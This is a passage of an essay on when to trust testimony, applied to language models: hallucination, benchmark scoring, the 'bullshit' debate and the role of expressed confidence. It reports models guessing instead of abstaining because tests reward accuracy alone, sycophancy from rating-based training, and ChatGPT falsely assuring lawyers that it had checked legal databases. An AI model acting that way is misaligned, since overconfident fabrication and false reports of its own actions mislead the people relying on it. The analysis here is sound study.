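Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, replies that the experiments leave out most of what listeners rely on. She imagines researchers who test people's eyesight in a room full of holograms and trick mirrors and conclude that eyesight is unreliable. In the lie-detection experiments, judges see strangers for a few seconds and have little to judge by except the strangers' manner. In ordinary life, a listener may know whether the speaker has a motive to lie, whether he has lied before, and whether people like him usually tell the truth about this subject. The listener can also treat a claim with some doubt instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

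Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, some of which may also help them choose partners for cooperation. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people compare what they hear with what they already believe, and that they are more likely to reject true information than to accept false. Herbert grants that the lie-detection studies don't seem to test this kind of check. Their results are therefore compatible with listeners being good at screening claims by content.

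We also learn little from these studies about mistakes and bluffing. Liars in the experiments know the truth and say something else, and the judges have to notice that. The casino lecturer from the previous section believes what he says, so there is no deceit to detect, and a bluffer may not know the truth. Fricker points out that incompetence is often a greater danger to listeners than lying. Michaelian set competence aside, assuming that listeners who monitor speakers and listeners who trust them both judge competence by what they already know about the speaker.

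Background knowledge about a speaker can help a listener much more than his manner can. Suppose half the friend's answers are about football, where he is right 90% of the time, and half are about medicine, where he is right 50% of the time. If she believes only his answers about football, 90% of the answers she accepts will be true, compared with 70% if she believes everything. Judging him by his manner would raise the figure from 70% to only about 73%, even if people could spot honest mistakes as well as they spot lies. But this example shows only how useful such knowledge would be. Fricker leaves open how well people actually filter what they hear, and expects the answer to vary between social settings.

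Her example is Ella, a teenager whose friends rarely lie and look guilty when they do, so she can usually tell. Then her family moves, and she joins a school where many pupils lie often and well. The same skills no longer protect her. Comparing claims with existing beliefs also has limits. It can't help a listener who has no opinion about, say, the date of a treaty, and it misleads a listener whose opinion is wrong.

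### A source already known to be unreliable

When a source has a poor record, a listener should ask for reasons first, and defenders of default trust can agree. They accept that evidence against a speaker can cancel the default, and Fricker counts a record of inaccuracy as such evidence. A listener who knows that the friend gets 30% of such questions wrong therefore has evidence against him.

She can ask for reasons and still give his answer some weight before he supplies any, because his record is itself a reason. To be more confident than his record allows, she needs a reason that applies to this claim. If he says that the museum opens on Mondays, for instance, she could be more confident on learning that he walks past it every Monday or has just read the notice on its door. She can also still believe him by default on subjects where his record doesn't apply, such as whether he has a headache,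 even if he is unreliable about treaties.

Questioning a source who sounds sure but is often wrong takes effort and can cause offence, so believing him by default may still seem attractive. A listener can avoid much of the effort and offence by asking "how do you know?" only when she would act on what he tells her. If he says he is sure but can't say where he learned it, she can judge the claim only by how often he has been right before.

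### Reasons a non-expert can find

A listener has more trouble finding reasons to believe a speaker when she could not judge his claims even if he explained them. Alvin Goldman discussed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a non-expert has to choose between two experts who disagree, and he listed five kinds of evidence she could use.

A homeowner with a crack in her wall consults two surveyors. One says the house is sinking and needs new foundations, while the other says the crack is old and harmless. She can start with their arguments. She may not be able to assess a claim about clay soil, but she can notice whether one surveyor answers the other's objections or keeps avoiding them. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence that one of them knows more. The evidence misleads her when the less competent surveyor is better at debating, and a fluent bluffer has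 an advantage because he always has an answer ready.

She could also ask other surveyors which of the two they agree with. A majority is weaker evidence if its members all got their opinion from the same person. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. They would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. Ten surveyors who each inspected the wall would be much better evidence than ten who read the first surveyor's report.

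*Credentials* let her rely on people who have already assessed the surveyors. A degree or licence means that an institution has judged someone competent, and Goldman groups these with other experts' appraisals of a person's expertise. Fricker defends a rougher version, in which people trust the man at the garage in oily overalls holding a spanner. She admits that it works only in a reasonably well-ordered society. It would fail if medical schools produced incompetent doctors, and it doesn't reveal which members of an otherwise competent profession are incompetent. Credentials can also mislead when their holder strays outside his subject, as when a licensed surveyor gives his views on vaccines.

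The homeowner should also look at the surveyors' *interests and biases*. If the first surveyor's brother lays foundations, his advice is weaker evidence, because he might have given it even if the wall were sound. But someone with a stake in the advice can still be right, and the homeowner may not know about the brother. Comparing the two surveyors' motives also won't reveal a bias they share, such as a profession-wide habit of recommending expensive work to avoid being sued.

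Goldman's last kind of evidence is each expert's *track record*, which he thinks may be the best of the five. A non-expert who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. The homeowner could ask what became of other cracks each surveyor had called harmless, but she may struggle to find out, and she would learn little from a few cases.

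All five can support the wrong expert, and they can mislead at the same time. A charming surveyor with an impressive title may win the argument and the approval of colleagues impressed by the same things. The homeowner therefore gains most from evidence that would have looked different if he were wrong. This is often true of an outcome she can check herself, but usually not of his manner.

### Whether reliability is enough

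Under Fricker's 1994 test, a hearer judges whether a speaker is sincere and competent, but some speakers who fail it still say reliable things. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a schoolteacher who believes on religious grounds that evolution did not happen. Stella accepts that the scientific evidence points the other way and thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. She prepares careful notes from good sources and tells her class that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. Lackey thinks the children learn this from her, even though she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it herself.

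A child who noticed Stella's insincerity and stopped listening would lose a true belief. The case suggests that listeners should care how reliable a speaker's statements are, which usually but not necessarily depends on what the speaker believes. One could therefore ask how reliable a language model's statements are without settling whether it believes anything or can testify.

But the children may also need some reason to think that Stella is reliable. Lackey requires the speaker's statement to be reliable and the listener to have positive reasons for believing it. Herbert discusses Sanford Goldberg's character Polyanna, who has no such reasons. She believes whatever people tell her and would continue to even if she had grounds for doubt. Goldberg thinks her beliefs are unjustified. Herbert replies that if she lives among very honest people, her beliefs come from a reliable process, so a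 strict reliabilist has no obvious ground for denying that she knows what they tell her.

In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker considers the reverse case, a listener who has good reasons to trust an unreliable source. Cyril's wife, Maud, has always been honest with him, but she has recently begun an affair. When she comes home late, she says that she was working. Usually this is true, but sometimes she was with her lover, and she lies so well that Cyril can't tell the difference. Fricker thinks that when Maud really was working, Cyril knows it, even though she could easily have been lying and he would still have believed her. She compares him to someone who gets to the chemist in time to buy his medicine, but only by luck, because it is open late that day without his knowing it.

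Philosophers who think that knowledge can't depend on this kind of luck will disagree, and Fricker offers the judgement as an intuition that others may not share. To accommodate this intuition, she suggests that people keep a rough list of ways of getting knowledge, including learning from someone who knows. A method belongs on the list if it is generally reliable, even if it is unreliable in one person's unusual situation. She still requires the listener to believe responsibly, so if Cyril found out about the affair, he could no longer simply take Maud's word, even on the evenings when she was telling the truth.

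A listener who wants calibrated trust needs more than reliability. Polyanna's trust never changes, so if she moved to Ella's new school, she would believe the liars there as readily as she had believed her old neighbours. Cyril trusts Maud too much on some evenings, but he has reasons for trusting her and would trust her less if he learned what she was doing.

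## What kind of source a language model is

When a listener doubts a friend's answer, she can imagine how he might have gone wrong. Perhaps he misread his source, or never checked and doesn't want to admit it. Neither explanation fits a language model, so she needs to know how a model produces answers before she can judge when one is likely to be false.

### How a model comes to state falsehoods

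Developers train a language model on a huge collection of writing, adjusting it until it assigns a high probability to the words that actually come next. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, notes that this often produces true statements. Far more people have written that the capital of France is Paris than that it is Berlin, so "Paris" is the more likely word. But when the collection contains little about a subject, some words are still more likely than others, and the statement they form may be false. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*.

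One might blame errors in the training text, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that a model would produce falsehoods even if that text contained none. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Take statements about birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Someone could mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones and use the model to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

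error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The exact version subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. They are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text. An example shows where the 2 comes from. A model with no information about someone's birthday sorts statements about it into true and false no better than a coin toss, so it gets half of them wrong. If it has to supply a date, it will be wrong nearly every time, because only one date in 365 is right.

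Errors should therefore be rare where the text follows a pattern, as in spelling, and common where it doesn't, as with birthdays, since nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. To estimate how many such facts a model is missing, Kalai and colleagues use the share that appear only once in its training text. In the same way, if 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she has seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a species she has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Countries' capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

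In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

In a second stage, developers train the model further, typically on people's ratings of its answers. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that this makes the model more helpful but also causes *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user. The second stage can also reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think that models still guess too often instead of answering "I don't know" because of how developers score them.

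Most of the popular tests they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess right on one in ten of the others. It scores 60 with no errors if it abstains on those 40, and 64 with 36 errors if it guesses. Developers who choose the higher-scoring version will therefore choose the one that guesses.

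Something similar happened on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so they know how developers use such scores, but they also have an interest in finding that hallucination is fixable rather than inherent.

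They propose telling the model how a test will penalise errors, and they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, a wrong answer in effect lost nine points and a right one earned one point, so answering made sense only if the model had more than a 90% chance of being right. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. So fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were right. When the penalty was three points, fewer than 75% were. Even if a user tells a model to answer only when it is nearly certain, its answers may not be nearly certain to be true.

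### What an error rate counts

Published error rates are easy to misread because they leave out different things. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, a record for the test, and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Both figures can be correct only if the hallucination rate excludes the questions the model got right. Out of 100 questions, it would have got 57 right, answered about 38 of the other 43 wrong, and presumably declined the remaining five or so. About 60% of its answers were therefore right. A user who thought that nearly 90% were wrong would trust it far too little.

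Some tests ask about things that don't exist, so the only right response is to decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". The models gave false information in 33.6% of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small older model. GPT-5 itself correctly rejected 97.5% of the invented names.

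A program that answered "NA" to every question would have got a perfect score on this test, so testers also have to ask about real things to find out whether a model can tell what it has information about from what it doesn't. *PhantomBench* (2026) did this with older models. Those that often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline relatively many questions about real ones, so some of their apparent reliability came from a general tendency to decline.

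The wording of the question mattered too. The models tested in *PhantomBench* made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but gave false answers only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A user who comes across an unfamiliar term can therefore avoid some errors by asking whether it is real before asking what it means.

A score is also a poor guide to questions unlike those in the test. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three in each of ten attempts, and models from Meta and Anthropic did similarly badly, sometimes answering six or seven. Newer models may count letters correctly, but this failure is still surprising in a system that rarely gets a capital city wrong. Elizabeth Fricker's assumption of competence on easy subjects therefore doesn't carry over to a model, because what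 is easy for people may be hard for the model.

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) doubts that it makes sense to give a chatbot a single reliability figure. The figure for one chatbot wouldn't apply to another, companies change their models between conversations, and the answers depend on the topic and the exact wording of the question. Separate figures for each kind of question would solve part of this problem, as they do for the friend who knows football better than medicine. But those figures could be out of date within a month if the company replaced its model, whereas the friend's knowledge will probably change little in that time.

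Web search should prevent some errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none of them searched the web, and all three got both the title and the year wrong. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that searching can't bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions are unanswerable. It adds that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. If a search for someone's birthday finds nothing, the model can guess or say "I don't know", and a test that scores only accuracy rewards the guess.

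### Whether to call it bullshit

A model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Several philosophers have concluded that it produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, which is speech without concern for whether it is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued this in 2024. They call the models "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). They think "bullshit" describes the models better than "hallucination" does and makes their behaviour easier to predict.

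Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Both involve indifference to the truth, but *hard* bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, while *soft* bullshit doesn't. Whether a model can produce the hard kind depends on whether it has intentions. Hicks and colleagues are confident that it produces at least the soft kind, because they take indifference to the truth to mean only having no attitude towards it, which is true of something with no attitudes at all.

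Fisher thinks this argument is too quick. Stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi", but nobody would accuse them of bullshitting, because they aren't saying anything. If a model has no intentions, perhaps it isn't saying anything either. She therefore defines *mindless bullshitting* without mentioning attitudes, as producing a statement in response to a factual question without first assessing whether the statement is true. By this definition, a model bullshits whenever it simply predicts the next word, but it could stop if its developers added a way of checking.

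In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major emerging soaked and smiling. A month later, its answer to the same question was that there was no record of this. Fisher uses the change to show how a check might work, though she reports that other users could still get false accounts. A system could compare its draft with published sources before showing it to the user, or retrieve the answer from a source to begin with. It could also pass calculations to a program such as Wolfram|Alpha.

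Fisher sets a low standard for not being a bullshitter. She accepts that a model that meets it may still have bad sources and give a false answer, just as a person who believes a poor newspaper and repeats it isn't a bullshitter. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between failing to get things right and not trying, but a user who wants a true answer also needs the check to work.

David Tigard has another objection to calling models bullshitters. According to Ethical Psychology's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025), he thinks their output may resemble bullshit, but they lack the aims Frankfurt attributes to a bullshitter. Language Log settles on the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". One reader commented there that the models' sellers do have motives, but are liars rather than bullshitters if they misrepresent their products.

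In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) finds that the 2025 replies to Hicks and colleagues by Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan address the original argument on its own terms only partly or not at all. He argues that applying Frankfurt's account of bullshit to ChatGPT has implausible implications, and that asking what functions such a system has is more instructive. He also presents evidence that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education.

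The label is useful to a user if it helps predict the model's errors. It does predict that they will sound plausible and be as fluently written as the truths, and that one correct answer will not show that the model is reliable. But it doesn't predict which questions the model will get wrong. Indifference to truth applies equally to capitals and birthdays, yet a model gets capitals right far more often. Kalai and colleagues can explain the difference by how often each fact appears in the training text.

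The label can also mislead people who, like Landes, take it to mean that the output is uninformative. If a truth appears in the training text much more often than any rival falsehood, the model will usually state the truth, and its answer should make a listener considerably more confident in that claim.

The label fits worst when a model's answer depends on something that would have been different if the answer were false. If a model runs a program to add up a column of figures, different figures would have changed the total it reports. A model that describes real species but declines to describe invented ones is also responding to a relevant difference between them, even if it never looks anything up. Such systems can still make mistakes, and a user may not be able to tell from a fluent answer whether the model ran a check. Fisher notes that ChatGPT sometimes failed to complete its exchange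 with Wolfram|Alpha.

### Whether its output is testimony

Philosophers also disagree about whether a model gives testimony. When a student tells Magnus that she is from Vermont, he assumes she knows where she is from and is sincere. On most accounts, knowing something requires believing it, and being sincere means saying what you believe. Magnus holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so it makes no sense to trust them the way people trust a speaker. He leaves open what belief is, but thinks anyone who credits chatbots with knowledge and sincerity has to show that these are relevantly like human knowledge and sincerity.

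Other philosophers have looked for a new category. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call the output of such systems *quasi-testimony*. Freiman has since classed the beliefs people get from it as *technology-based* rather than testimony-based. A separate category makes some sense, because a chatbot's answer is a sentence, like a stranger's directions, but it comes from a device, like a thermometer reading.

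Fintan Mallory thinks that people who read a chatbot's output as meaningful assertion are engaging in make-believe. Magnus replies that a reader could also pretend that the chatbot is sincere, but that this wouldn't give her a reason to believe it. C. Thi Nguyen suggests that people can trust objects by ceasing to question them. Magnus accepts that people do this, but thinks they shouldn't do it with chatbots.

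Lacking beliefs doesn't by itself make a source untrustworthy, as Lackey's case of the schoolteacher Stella suggests. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, though the website has no beliefs.

The absence of a speaker does matter for accountability, however, because a model risks none of the social penalties that Herbert argues keep most people honest. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers $5,000 after they cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it produced an assurance that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not search. A colleague who gave that assurance would have risked his job, but only the lawyers faced a penalty.

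ChatGPT's developer has a reputation to protect and, unlike the model, can lose customers. But a company whose model answers huge numbers of questions doesn't vouch for each answer as a colleague would. Magnus also observes that when a chatbot stops giving a notoriously bad answer, its developers may have made it more accurate in general or only suppressed that answer. If a company's reputation depends partly on accuracy scores, it has a reason to prefer a model that guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

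### Magnus's five strategies

Magnus asks whether a reader should believe a chatbot's answer without independent confirmation. Knowing how the system works isn't enough to decide, because the answers also depend on training data that companies keep partly secret. He thinks nobody could sensibly estimate how likely an answer is to be true, even with all the details. He therefore considers five strategies people already use to judge claims they find online, and argues that each works badly for chatbots.

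The first is to rely on *authority*, believing established sources and doubting disreputable ones. Magnus thinks that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world they talk about. A model trained on everything people say about chess, including games, commentary and gossip, might play quite well for a while and then make an illegal move, or tell a story about Bobby Fischer instead of making a move.

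In an apparent counterexample, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on move records from the board game Othello and found compelling evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus answers that a chatbot's training text also includes discussion of Shakespeare's *Othello* and the history of the game, any of which might influence its next move. But if a model can represent a board after training on only lists of moves, then models trained on text can represent some things besides text. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the world a chatbot represents, and how reliably.

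His argument about quotations is stronger. A chatbot that writes a literature review from its training alone may invent references, because quoting accurately requires consulting the sources. This objection is weaker against a model that consults the sources and reports them correctly.

Readers also judge a source by its style. Magnus borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in a subject's language, and *contributory expertise*, which is the ability to do the work. Some people have only the fluency, but the two usually go together because it is hard to learn to talk like a physicist without learning some physics. Developers train chatbots to produce text that resembles existing writing, including writing by experts, so a chatbot's fluency is no sign that its physics is right.

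The third strategy, judging the plausibility of the content, still works for rejecting claims. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. It replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone could see was false from the name. But Magnus thinks that plausibility should add little to our trust in an answer. People usually indicate when they are guessing, so a listener can give more weight to what they assert outright. Magnus argues that a chatbot doesn't separate guesses from assertions, and that its expressions of confidence are unrelated to whether its claims are true.

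A reader might instead *test the source on what she already knows* and, if it does well, trust it on the rest of the subject. Magnus calls this "calibration", though it is different from being a calibrated source. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in philosophy, quite well and then give terrible answers about the related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. Kalai and colleagues' account suggests that this was no coincidence, because obscure subjects appear rarely in the training text and are also the ones a reader is least likely to know about. A chatbot may therefore become unreliable at about the point where the reader can no longer check it.

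Asking a chatbot a question to test whether it can be trusted can even cause an error in its next answer. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information, but when he asked about inductive risk first, it then produced several paragraphs about the thesis. Magnus used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and later models may behave differently.

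The last strategy is *sampling*, consulting several sources and believing only what appears in more than one. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. He also sees little reason to ask a chatbot at all if the reader is consulting traditional sources too.

Kalai and colleagues found that asking a language model the same question twice can help catch its errors. They had four models from 2025 answer every SimpleQA question twice, and withheld the answer if the same model judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also removed some correct answers. Two matching answers can still be wrong, since a model that miscounts the letters in a word may miscount them the same way again.

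Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot, since there may be other strategies and people can combine these five. He argues that even if people use chatbots only for early drafts, someone still has to check those drafts for accuracy. His own rough drafts at least show which statements he thinks are facts and which are speculation.

Many people once had similar worries about Wikipedia because readers didn't know who had written its articles. They came to accept it, partly because they got used to it and partly because Wikipedia changed its policies to make misinformation harder to introduce. Magnus doesn't see what equivalent change could be made to a chatbot, or know whether companies would want to make it. Until then, he would follow a rule adapted from Collins that people should trust a chatbot only if they can clearly explain why.

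## Using the speaker's confidence as a guide

When people don't know an answer, they may trust whichever colleague or chatbot sounds most certain. Psychologists call this the *confidence heuristic*. It often works with people who sound surer of some things than others, as most do, but it doesn't help with someone who sounds equally sure of everything.

### When the surer speaker knows more

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Ben knows nothing about either place, while Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one. Ava will probably argue for it more confidently than Ben could argue for the other, and it makes sense for him to give way even if she never mentions her sister. This works because people usually sound more confident when they know more, and because Ava and Ben both want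 a good dinner. A used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for five more years may also know more than his customer. But he wants to sell the car, so his confidence shouldn't persuade her.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs who gained by cooperating. In their first experiment, 56 students tried to pick a culprit from nine photographs. Each had a computer-made likeness of the culprit that their partner couldn't see. One partner's likeness was good, and the other's didn't look much like anybody in the photographs. After talking for up to two minutes, each student chose a face. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if they agreed on an innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

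In a pilot study, people working alone with the poor likenesses had picked the culprit 7% of the time. Students who had the same likenesses but could talk to a better-informed partner did so 60% of the time. Talking slightly hurt the better-informed partners, who picked the culprit 66% of the time, compared with 73% for people working alone with the good likenesses.

The second experiment used plain shapes instead of faces, so there was little to discuss except how sure each person was. The partner with good evidence prevailed in 86% of trials and the other in 8%. A third experiment produced almost the same result. Pairs who typed messages from separate rooms did not differ significantly from pairs who talked face to face, so people can evidently pick up confidence from text alone.

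Participants may have used who answered first as a cue. In the third experiment, the partner with good evidence was first to suggest an answer in 73% of trials. But people who often suggested an answer first, and people with dominant personalities, also tended to be more persuasive when their evidence was poor, which suggests one way the heuristic can fail.

Relative confidence was a better guide than absolute confidence. In the pilot study for the shapes, people with poor evidence were essentially guessing between two options, but rated their confidence above 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who chose correctly with good evidence averaged 88. A listener could safely follow the more confident of two people, but would have been wrong to treat a rating of 70 as a sign of knowledge.

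Nobody in these experiments could gain by bluffing, but many professional advisers earn money when people take their advice, whether or not it is right. Van Zant (2021) cites research in which financial advisers' overconfidence led to excessive trading and lawyers' over-optimistic forecasts led clients to pursue costly lawsuits.

A penalty for being wrong can discourage speakers from overstating their confidence, even when their interests differ from the listener's. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that a speaker who expresses more confidence commits herself more strongly to what she says. If it turns out to be unreliable, she is penalized, perhaps by a loss of reputation, and this risk gives others a reason to believe her. By this account, a listener has more reason to believe a colleague who says "definitely" than a stranger on a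 train who says it, because the colleague will still be at work next week.

The speaker also needs a way to find out when she is wrong. Gruning and Krueger hold that confidence is a valuable sign of expertise in some settings but not in *wicked* ones, where feedback is noisy, late or hard to get. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a pundit who predicts a treaty's effects may wait ten years for an answer, and by then people will disagree about what the treaty caused.

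Even an honest speaker can become more confident because of how other people react. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a hesitant witness could become surer after a police officer told her that she had clearly picked the right suspect. By the trial, the jury would see an honest witness who was highly confident, partly because of what the officer had said. It therefore helps to know how sure someone was before other people reacted.

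### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied how one mistake affects a witness's credibility in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first of their two experiments, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. When the key witness made no errors, students found an absolutely sure witness more credible than an uncertain one. When the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half, they found the uncertain witness more credible. An uncertain witness who made this mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

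In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the uncertain one after learning that both had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

The switch makes sense if listeners are working out how far to trust each witness. Unlike a witness who hedged her mistaken claim, one who was certain of hers has shown that she can be certain of something false, and her account of the accident may be another example. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney similarly conclude that people assume confidence is a good sign until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy, and then judge her by that match. People may learn to do this as they grow up. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults gave lower ratings to speakers whose confidence didn't match their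 accuracy, but children aged five and six did not, although they did take account of confidence and accuracy.

Some overconfident people keep their good reputation even after others learn that they performed poorly. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked participants to compare a confident person with a cautious one as possible collaborators or advisers, then revealed how well each had performed. Participants preferred the confident person at first. After learning of a poor performance, they still preferred the confident person if he had shown his confidence only in his manner, but thought less of him than of the cautious person if he had put it into words.

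Tenney and colleagues explain this by deniability. Someone who speaks loudly might be 60% sure or 95% sure, and he can later say that he never claimed to be certain. His confident manner did count against him in one condition, where it clearly referred to a claim that could be proved false. The friend who always sounds sure probably benefits from this vagueness. Asking him "how sure are you, out of a hundred?" gets a specific answer that can be checked later.

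All this depends on the listener finding out about the errors. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied how easy the errors were to discover. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an estimate from an adviser and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the adviser, who was in fact fictional, had seen the whole body. Over five consecutive photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% sure.

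In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They rated the advisers' credibility from 1 to 5. Confident advisers scored 4.00 when they were right and 2.23 when they were wrong, while unconfident ones scored 3.67 and 2.84. As in the courtroom experiments, participants gave the lowest ratings to confident advisers who were repeatedly wrong.

The second study had 377 participants. Some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some could buy it, and some received none. The table shows how far they moved, on average, from their first estimate towards the adviser's.

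| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row is small enough to be chance. With free feedback, participants followed the accurate advisers and largely ignored how sure each adviser claimed to be. Without it, they could not tell good advisers from bad, so they followed the confident ones.

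When participants could buy feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Participants who bought none moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 42% of the way towards an unconfident one's. Among those who did buy feedback, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

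Participants could have had good reason not to buy feedback. It cost one lottery ticket, while each photograph could earn at most two, and it arrived only after the participant had settled on an estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. Buying less feedback on the confident advisers is harder to defend, because participants followed them more closely and a bad one would do more damage. Checking an adviser who claims to be 95% sure wastes a ticket if he really is right 95% of the time, but a listener who skips the check on that assumption will never find out if it is wrong.

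Sah's bad advisers were also unusually easy to catch because they were wrong five times in a row. But the friend with the 70% record has a 53% chance of getting at least four of his first five answers right.

### Why it helps if confidence varies

Suppose two sources are each right 75% of the time. One always sounds certain. The other says she is 90% sure of half her claims and 60% sure of the rest, and she is right at those rates. Out of 100 claims, she says "90%" about 45 of the 75 true ones and five of the 25 false ones. She is therefore three times as likely to say "90%" about a true claim as about a false one (45/75 divided by 5/25). Based on her record alone, the odds that a claim is true are 3 to 1. If she says "90%", the odds triple to 9 to 1, or 90%. She is half as likely to say "60%" about a true claim as about a false one, so hearing it lowers the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The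 first source sounds equally certain whether he is right or wrong, so the chance that any claim of his is true stays at 75%.

The listener can also use varied confidence to decide what to check, as with the two friends who were each right 70% of the time. If she can check half of each source's claims and catch every error in that half, 12.5% of the first source's claims will be undetected errors, compared with 5% of the second's. To do as well with the first source, she would have to check 80 of his 100 claims instead of 50.

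If the second source said "99%" and "85%" instead, she would be just as useful to someone who knew her well, since her surer claims would still be more often right. But a new listener who checks only claims below 80% would check nothing and accept all 25 errors. A listener can use a source's discrimination to decide which claims to check first, but without a track record to correct the numbers by, she can take them at face value only if the source is well calibrated.

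Some people already seem to look for varied confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Those who did worse on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did better tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers more expert, unless an expert could reasonably be certain in that situation. For example, someone who is 99% sure that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain is not a worse source for saying so.

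Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied. This held even when an adviser's average confidence was lower, as long as he varied it more. Varied confidence is a better cue than a confident tone, because a source who always sounds equally sure isn't showing the listener which claims are weaker. But a bluffer could fake it by using "probably" and "definitely" at random. He would sound thoughtful, even though the claims he called definite would be no more reliable than the rest.

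### How sure a language model sounds

People usually have only the text to go by when judging a language model's answer. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's trust in a model's answers with the model's own probability that each answer was right, which the people couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". The models were GPT-3.5 (2022), PaLM 2 (2023) and GPT-4o mini (2024).

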